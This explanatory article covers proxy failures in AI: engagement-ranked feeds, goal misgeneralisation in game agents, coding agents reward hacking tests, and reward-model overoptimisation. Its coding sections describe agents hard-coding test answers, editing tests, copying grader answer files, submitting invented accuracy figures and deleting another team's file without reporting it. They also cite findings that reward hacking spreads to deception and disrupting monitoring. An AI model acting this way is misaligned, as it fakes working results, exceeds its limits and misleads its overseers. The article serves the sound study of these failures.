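In a simple version of the model, content with quality q and tricks g gets engagement of q + g and gives the user a benefit of 1 + q − g. The user leaves if the benefit would be negative. A creator with quality 2 can therefore add tricks up to 3, which raises engagement to 5 and reduces the user's benefit to 0. A creator with the same quality and no tricks would give the user a benefit of 3 but lose the recommendation, because engagement would be only 2.

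If the platform instead chose at random among posts users would accept, creators would have no reason to spend anything on quality or tricks, and the user's benefit would be 1. Competition for engagement can therefore improve posts and still leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

Immorlica and colleagues also prove that ranking by engagement can reduce engagement. With a fixed set of posts, no other ranking produces more engagement. But once creators respond to the ranking, ranking by quality can produce more in some versions of the model where users differ in how many tricks they tolerate. Platforms could not easily apply this result because they usually cannot measure quality directly.

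Another result is that better posts tend to contain more tricks, because users will tolerate more tricks in a good post. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in Milli and colleagues' data and found that angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed. This is weak support, since likes are a form of engagement and may not measure quality.

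The model also assumes that users can judge a post before they open it. Clickbait works largely because they cannot, so real creators may be able to leave users worse off than if they had skipped the post.

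## Game-playing agents trained with the coin always in the same place

People chose the proxies in the medical and platform cases, but a reinforcement learning agent can learn a proxy that nobody chose, even when its designers reward exactly the outcome they want. In the best-known example, agents trained on video game levels with a coin always at the end ran past the coin when researchers put it somewhere else.

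In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In the experiments below, researchers usually stop training before the test, so the agent can't correct its policy when the rewards stop coming.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The agent dies if it hits an obstacle, and the coin is the only source of reward.

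In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place within reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

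Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so most of its successes must have been accidental. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that treated it as invisible, so the coin may have had some influence on their agent's behavior.

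When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere in the level.

Agents in other games needed more varied training. In one maze, a mouse learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese in a larger region around that corner, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

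The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin or simply to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

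### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which the match was looser. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key.

Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

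### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent could do the intended task with a little retraining, but not that it represents a goal internally or desires anything. An agent that bumps into walls at random has lost its skills, so its failure is not goal misgeneralisation.

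Choosing the wrong reward is also a different problem. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded agents for reaching the right-hand end, an agent that ran past the coin to get there would have received the full reward. The actual reward was for collecting the coin, so that agent received nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a mistaken reward. AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but no more accurate.

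The remedies also differ. Designers can fix a mistaken reward by rewriting it, but CoinRun's reward was already correct. It was consistent with two goals on every training level, so the agent could have learned to distinguish them only from levels where they conflicted.

### Whether the link changed

As with the expert and novice writers, how the CoinRun test is classified depends on what the analyst records. If the analyst records only whether the agent reached the end, the link between reaching the end and getting the reward has changed, because reaching the end used to guarantee the coin and no longer does. Recording the coin's position as well makes the change an input shift, since touching the coin still earns the reward on every level, but levels with the coin in the middle have become common.

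Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the second description precise. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal and sort levels into two types:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than C. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less.)

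In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The rules of the game and the true goal stay the same, so this is formally an input shift.

Suppose an agent that always runs right gets the coin on every ordinary level and on 55% of levels with a moved coin. If 2% of training levels have a moved coin, its success rate in training is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 0.991. If every test level has a moved coin, the rate falls to 0.55. The agent's success rate on each type of level stays the same, so the entire drop of 0.441 comes from the larger share of levels with a moved coin.

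The example also shows why training may fail to correct the agent. Ignoring the coin lowers its return by only 0.009 in training, compared with 0.45 at test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result for returns between 0 and 1. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then one of those policies pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In deployment, that policy falls short of the best possible return by more than βC. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy.

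In the original experiment α was zero, so the training records contained no moved coins from which to calculate a success rate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training setting but conflict in a new one, a fully capable agent can pass training and then pursue the wrong goal. Unlike the doctors and platforms in the earlier cases, CoinRun's designers had the complete rules of the environment, so they could have generated levels with moved coins at any time.

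Describing the failure as an input shift works less well when the agent can't see what has changed. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. Researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could learn that the bot was unreliable only from the penalties, whereas a coin's position is visible on the screen, so this case is closer to a change in the link between proxy and outcome.

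An agent can also cause the shift itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, apples earn a reward, monsters attack, and shields destroy monsters. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step games mostly collected shields. In 200-step games that were otherwise the same, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

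### Training on the levels with the most regret

If the levels that separate the two goals are rare, a training method could look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that runs to an empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret. Minimax-regret training seeks the policy with the lowest regret on its worst mix of levels.

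Regret works better than low reward for picking levels because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, and regret is also zero because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues picked levels by low reward, impossible levels usually made up about 80% of the selection and the agents learned little.

A policy that sees the whole level can in principle play every level optimally, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, its return is therefore within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

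This guarantee assumes that the training method can find the levels with the most regret, that the set of possible levels includes those the agent will meet later, and that the reward is correct on all of them. It also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters, as with the unreliable bot, because there may then be no single policy that is best in every case.

A program estimates the agent's regret on randomly generated levels, stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates, and trains the agent on levels from that set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this method, called robust prioritised level replay, and a more flexible one called ACCEL, which also randomly edits stored levels. They compared both with ordinary training, which uses each type of level as often as it naturally occurs.

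| Game | Common training levels | Rare training levels | Share of rare levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The 2% that greatly reduced failures in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner game, every version of regret-based training worked when 1% of levels were rare. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three games even when one level in 100,000 was rare. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train.

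### Where regret-based training failed

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues found by solving every maze. Designers can't do this for most realistic tasks, but they can estimate regret using the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

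The estimate fails because it depends on the agent's own past success. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent spends so much time collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now opens one chest every time, its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more. The program then discards a level that the agent needs.

Regret-based training also failed when the training set contained no rare levels and the edits could not create any. Allowing the edits to move the cheese solved this problem. But a designer must first choose to let the program change the cheese's position, and one who never thought of moving the cheese might not.

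In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) try to improve the estimate of regret by comparing the return the agent achieved with the highest return it predicted at any point during its attempt. A level scores high if the agent seemed close to success and then lost its chance. This method identified difficult mazes, including the few in which a locked door blocks the only route, better than earlier estimates did.

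The agent's predictions can be too optimistic on impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level it has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable levels on which the agent always fails. An agent with a proxy goal could always fail on a solvable level if it never reached the true goal by accident. Mead and colleagues tested the method on hard mazes, not on agents that had learned a proxy goal.

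Estimated regret is itself a proxy, and a program that optimises it can raise the estimate without raising the actual regret. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case involving PAIRED, a 2020 method that trains two agents and estimates regret as the difference between their scores. A third program designs the tasks and gets a higher reward when the difference is larger. In one experiment, this program appeared to make the task harder for one agent and easier for the other. The estimated regret rose, but the lower score was no longer evidence that the agent could have done better on the same task. The researchers never fully worked out how the program told the two agents apart.

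### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

All these methods need correct rewards on the rare levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without those rewards. Their algorithm compared images from the original training levels with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". After a person chose between them, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

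Knowing in advance which goal an agent will learn would be better still. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, in some cases followed by a second object. They then gave the agents a choice between two objects in 276 test environments. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

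Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and the order of the stages could change the final preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history with good accuracy. It is less clear how well such predictions apply to other agents. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained on a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

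Another option is to use a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and tests with moved goals and lava confirmed this. But the agent got stuck in those tests, so by Shah and colleagues' definition it had lost its skills rather than competently pursued the wrong goal.

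## Passing tests as a stand-in for working software

CoinRun's designers could reward the outcome itself because the game can detect when an agent touches the coin. No program can directly detect whether software does what its users need, so developers train coding agents (language models that write and edit software) by rewarding them for passing automated tests. Passing is good evidence that code works if its author was trying to make it work, but some agents often pass tests by means other than making the code work.

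### How tests score a coding agent

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. During reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a programming task and earns a reward if its code passes the tests. Developers also use tests to compare finished models. One popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects, as Epoch AI explains. The agent reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and a grader then runs tests that came with the human fix.

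A handful of tests can't cover every input, but they usually reveal a lot about code written by people. A programmer who wants to meet the specification (the description of what the code should do) writes a general rule, and a mistake in that rule tends to affect many inputs, probably including some of the tested ones.

People could also try to fool the tests, but they rarely do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares models with people who attempted the same tasks and had a financial incentive to score well. METR knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

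### A function that only passes its tests

Suppose a specification asks for a function that gives the number of days in any month. Three tests check February 2024, February 2023 and April 2023. This code passes all of them:

```
def days_in_month(year, month):
    answers = {(2024, 2): 29, (2023, 2): 28, (2023, 4): 30}
    return answers.get((year, month))
```

The code returns nothing for March 2023 or any other month not in the tests. A working function would need the length of every month and the rule for leap years. The code is a bypass because it passes the tests without containing the rule that normally makes code pass them. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. An agent can also cheat by editing the tests or by finding the answers in the grader's files.

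Cheating makes a passing test weaker evidence that code works. Suppose programmers write working code for 60% of tasks, and a tenth of their failed attempts pass by luck. Then 64% of their attempts pass, and 0.60 / 0.64 = 94% of the passing code works. Suppose an agent also writes working code for 60% of the tasks, but passes half of the rest by writing a list of answers like the one above. If a tenth of its other failed attempts pass by luck, its pass rate is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 82%, and only 0.60 / 0.82 = 73% of its passing code works. The agent's pass rate is 18 points higher than the programmers', but it produces no more working software.

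### Tests that contradict the specification

Cheating is hard to count because a dishonest pass looks the same as an honest one in the scores. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. It alters tests from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, so that the tests contradict the specification.

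In the "one-off" version, one test accepted only a wrong answer, such as 3 when the correct count was 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both the right answer and a wrong one. Agents were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test, so they could pass only by disobeying.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, used a wider range of methods. When one test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created a type of value that counted as equal to any text.

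These rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Some passes on the one-off tasks may also reflect a reasonable guess that the test was right and the description wrong. In real projects the two often don't match. OpenAI points out that developers write tests for one particular change, so the tests can be stricter than the problem description. This explanation doesn't apply to the conflicting tasks, because no correct program could satisfy both tests.

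### Cheating when an honest solution exists

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly. One task was to search a large log file for certain records, but an o3 agent found a file containing the grader's correct answers and copied them. Another task was to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. An agent based on DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty file.

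The rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An exploit can still produce a correct result, since the copied records were correct. But copying them does not show that the agent could find the records in a log without an answer file.

How often models cheat also depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs in one suite of software tasks, but in every run of one task from a suite on AI research. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in the research suite, perhaps because agents there could read the whole scoring program. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast calculation, but its code looked up the answer the grader had already computed and disabled a step the grader needed for accurate timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, so it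 probably had not misunderstood the task.

Cheating can substantially inflate test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating.

METR (2026) had a similar problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

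### Why input shift is not needed

Agents with the same score on the same tasks can still differ in how much of their passing code works. The cleanest evidence that cheating depends on the model is Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and initial training on text, but developers then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on example answers. On identical tasks, V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

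The mix of tasks did not change, so an input shift cannot explain the difference. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate because it rewards any code that passes the tests, but the models' later training differed in other ways, and each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks.

As in the example of expert and novice writers, recording another variable can restore a stable link between the proxy and the outcome. If an analyst knew which runs involved cheating, passing without cheating might indicate working software about equally well for both models. But no one can look up before a run whether the agent will cheat, and cheating can be hard to detect afterwards.

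How often the same model cheats also depends on what it has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

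Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, since most agents still copied it. The habit also carried over to new problems. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had seen an accepted cheat on the previous problem and 32% among those who had seen no earlier work. A developer who tested agents only one at a time would therefore underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

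### Cheating rates in December 2026

The security company Gray Swan publishes current cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
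| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than passing tests dishonestly. Its definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. The agent did free up the space, so this is a side effect rather than a bypass.

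The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best few models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst two is far too large to be due to chance. Google's models scored 8.0% and 62.8%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to whether a particular model's results are genuine.

### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

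Code can legitimately pass its tests and still be unsatisfactory. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 patches for bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

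Some patches did not fix the bug, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Tests don't measure how easy code is to maintain, so an agent can pass most of them with poor code even if it never tries to cheat.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. Newer models may also do better. The study is stronger evidence about what the tests miss than about how good coding agents are now.

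### What models learn from cheating in training

Cheating that earns rewards during training may affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, summarised in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

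*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that models' scores for misaligned behaviour rose clearly at about the time they began to reward hack, while models that never learned to reward hack showed no such rise.

Both studies tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer means disobeying instructions. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

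The researchers also tried to teach a model the same idea beforehand by training it on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view even in a debate, but the training did not prevent the wider misalignment. Nobody fully understands why prompts work better than this training. Inoculation is meant to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour, so it does not make passing tests a better proxy for working software.

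### How well the remedies work

Hiding the tests from the agent works best against cheating on contradictory tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that it cut successful cheating on SWE-bench to almost zero. But agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because the tests had given them useful information. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of this loss, though agents could still cheat by writing code for particular test cases.

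Other remedies have had very different effects in different experiments:

| Remedy | Tasks and models | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known exploits | Solvable tasks, several models | about 6.5% | about 0.8% | Thaman |
| Option to stop and ask for help | Conflicting SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
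| Strict instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| "Please do not cheat" | One AI research task, o3 | 80% | 80% | Rogero |
| Strict warnings | Cybersecurity, 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% | Kouremetis |

Blocking exploits has the best record on solvable tasks, since Thaman found no loss of correct solutions. For example, when o3 couldn't reach the folder with the answers, it searched the log without cheating. But developers can block only the exploits they think of. In its early submissions to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the contents of a hidden test suite.

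Extra tests that the agent never sees can also help catch cheating afterwards, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they added little to a review by another AI model. Code with an honest mistake can fail a hidden test too. Automatic reviewers also miss much of the cheating in large projects. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers caught 86 to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds.

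Instructions are easy to add but unreliable. None of the wordings METR tried on o3 brought cheating below 70%, though it ran each one only 20 times, so small differences between them could be chance. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warnings increased cheating in four models, and agents switched from searching the web for solutions to probing the testing system. The instructions that worked well for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests, which gave it an alternative when it could not pass. The option to ask for help worked in the same way, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

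Better specifications should help where tests and descriptions conflict by accident, because an honest agent would no longer fail for following the description. They would not have stopped o3 from looking up the grader's answer, since o3 could already state that the user did not want this.

Changes in training may have the largest effects, but they are the hardest for outsiders to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed both the test and the training, and does not say which change made the difference. Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on standard tasks used more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones.

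Developers could also penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this rewards cheating the monitor misses, and recommends using each discovery to repair the scoring program instead. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in later models could be concerning, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

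## AI judges and reward models as stand-ins for human judgement

Much of what people ask language models for, such as advice, explanations and summaries, has no automatic test. Developers want answers that people would judge good, but asking people about every answer is slow and expensive. So they often collect a limited number of human judgements and use a second model to predict the rest. These predictions tend to be reasonable for answers like those people rated, but can be badly wrong when a different model writes the answers.

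### How a second model scores answers

A reward model is a language model that developers have trained to give each answer a number. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and training adjusts the numbers until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

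An AI judge needs no special training, because developers ask a general-purpose language model to grade an answer. They use reward models mainly to train other models, and AI judges mainly to compare finished ones.

AI judges and reward models can both learn to favour length. Suppose people give one model's short answers an average of 5 out of 10 and its long answers an average of 8, because the long ones contain more information. A judge that only counted words could match these averages by giving every short answer 5 and every long answer 8. A second model bypasses the need for more information by padding every answer to the greater length. The judge gives these answers 8, but people give them 5 at most.

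Flattery can work the same way. If users are right 80% of the time, a model that agrees with them is usually right too, so a reward model may learn to favour agreement. A model that always agrees will then also score well in the 20% of cases where users are wrong.

### Over-optimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as developers optimise harder against a reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, who would have been too expensive for so many measurements. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model's scores, which they called gold scores, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels.

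They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The smaller model's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not have known when to stop.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which indicates how far a policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, they found that

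gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, so too much optimisation can wipe out the entire gain. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both led to better gold scores.

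Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model would shrink the gains but never reverse them, so it would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, but extra length may stop helping at lengths the data rarely include. If so, over-optimisation is closer to an input shift than to a mechanism change. Gao and colleagues also describe a causal version, in which length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long. Their experiment did not separate the extremal and causal explanations.

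*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, and found that a formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well.

More labels help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the possible gain grows roughly as

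√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is much smaller than log M, some of the information in the labels goes unused. If K is much larger, the extra optimisation brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores. The best gold score grew almost exactly in line with √log M. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so the exact curve is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse.

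### Calibrating a cheap judge with a few costly labels

Developers who only want to compare models can correct a judge's scores instead of trusting them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a method based on the surrogate index, which economists use to predict slow outcomes from early ones. It has three steps:

1. A cheap judge scores every answer from every policy.
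2. For a small share of one policy's answers, the developers also buy costly labels, and they fit a curve that converts scores into predicted labels.
3. They apply the curve to the other policies' scores and check it with a few costly labels for each policy.

In the simplest version, the predicted label cannot fall as the judge's score rises. The recommended version can fit more flexible patterns and also accounts for answer length, which removes some of the judge's bias toward long answers.

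Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. Five policies answered every prompt. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the costly labels were quality scores from GPT-5, rescaled from 0 to 1. A label from GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as a score from the judge.

The judge's raw scores put 91% of policy pairs in the right order, and calibration with answer length raised this to 94%. The figure reached 99% with all the prompts and costly labels for 5% of one policy's answers. This cost about $4 in total, compared with $55 for labelling all five policies' answers.

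The improvement was much greater for the policies' absolute scores. Landesberg and Narayan's 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value when calculated from raw scores. With calibration and a suitable way of estimating uncertainty, about 95% of the intervals contained it. These figures exclude one policy designed to make the method fail.

### The residual test

A calibration curve from one policy may be wrong for another. To find out, Landesberg and Narayan compare each costly label Y with the predicted label f(S, X), where S is the judge's score and X stands for other recorded information, such as the answer's length. The difference is the residual. If the curve predicts 0.7 for an answer and GPT-5 gives it 0.6, the residual is −0.1. The test asks whether the average residual under the new policy is zero:

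E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

The average residual equals the error in the policy's estimated average score, so passing means that any such error is too small to detect. If a policy fails, the developers should fit a new curve or report no absolute score.

| Policy | How it produced its answers | Residual test |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions | Used to fit the curve |
| Clone | The same model and instructions, with a different random seed | Passed |
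| Changed prompt | The same model with different instructions | Passed |
| Premium | The larger Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Deliberately poor and confusing answers | Failed, with an average of −0.31 |

The calibrated judge overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error did not change the ranking, but a developer who relied on the predicted score would have thought the policy far better than it was.

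Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 costly labels per policy. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 residuals has a standard error of 0.02. A gap of 0.31 would then be obvious, but a gap of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed. Errors can also cancel out, so a curve that overrates half the answers by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2 passes the test. They suggest checking separate bands of scores when more detail matters.

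### Why the prompts cannot explain the failure

All five policies answered the same prompts, so the answers changed but the mix of inputs did not. The curve already accounts for the unhelpful policy's different scores and answer lengths. The average label for a given score and length still changed, which is a mechanism change by the definition used here. Landesberg and Narayan draw the same distinction and suggest that a new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates.

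However, a high score can become weaker evidence of a good answer even if no new style has misled the judge. Suppose the judge gives a high score to 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 75% of the base policy's answers are good, then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.075) = 89% of its high-scoring answers are good. If only 15% of the unhelpful policy's answers are good, the same error rates give 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.255) = 32%.

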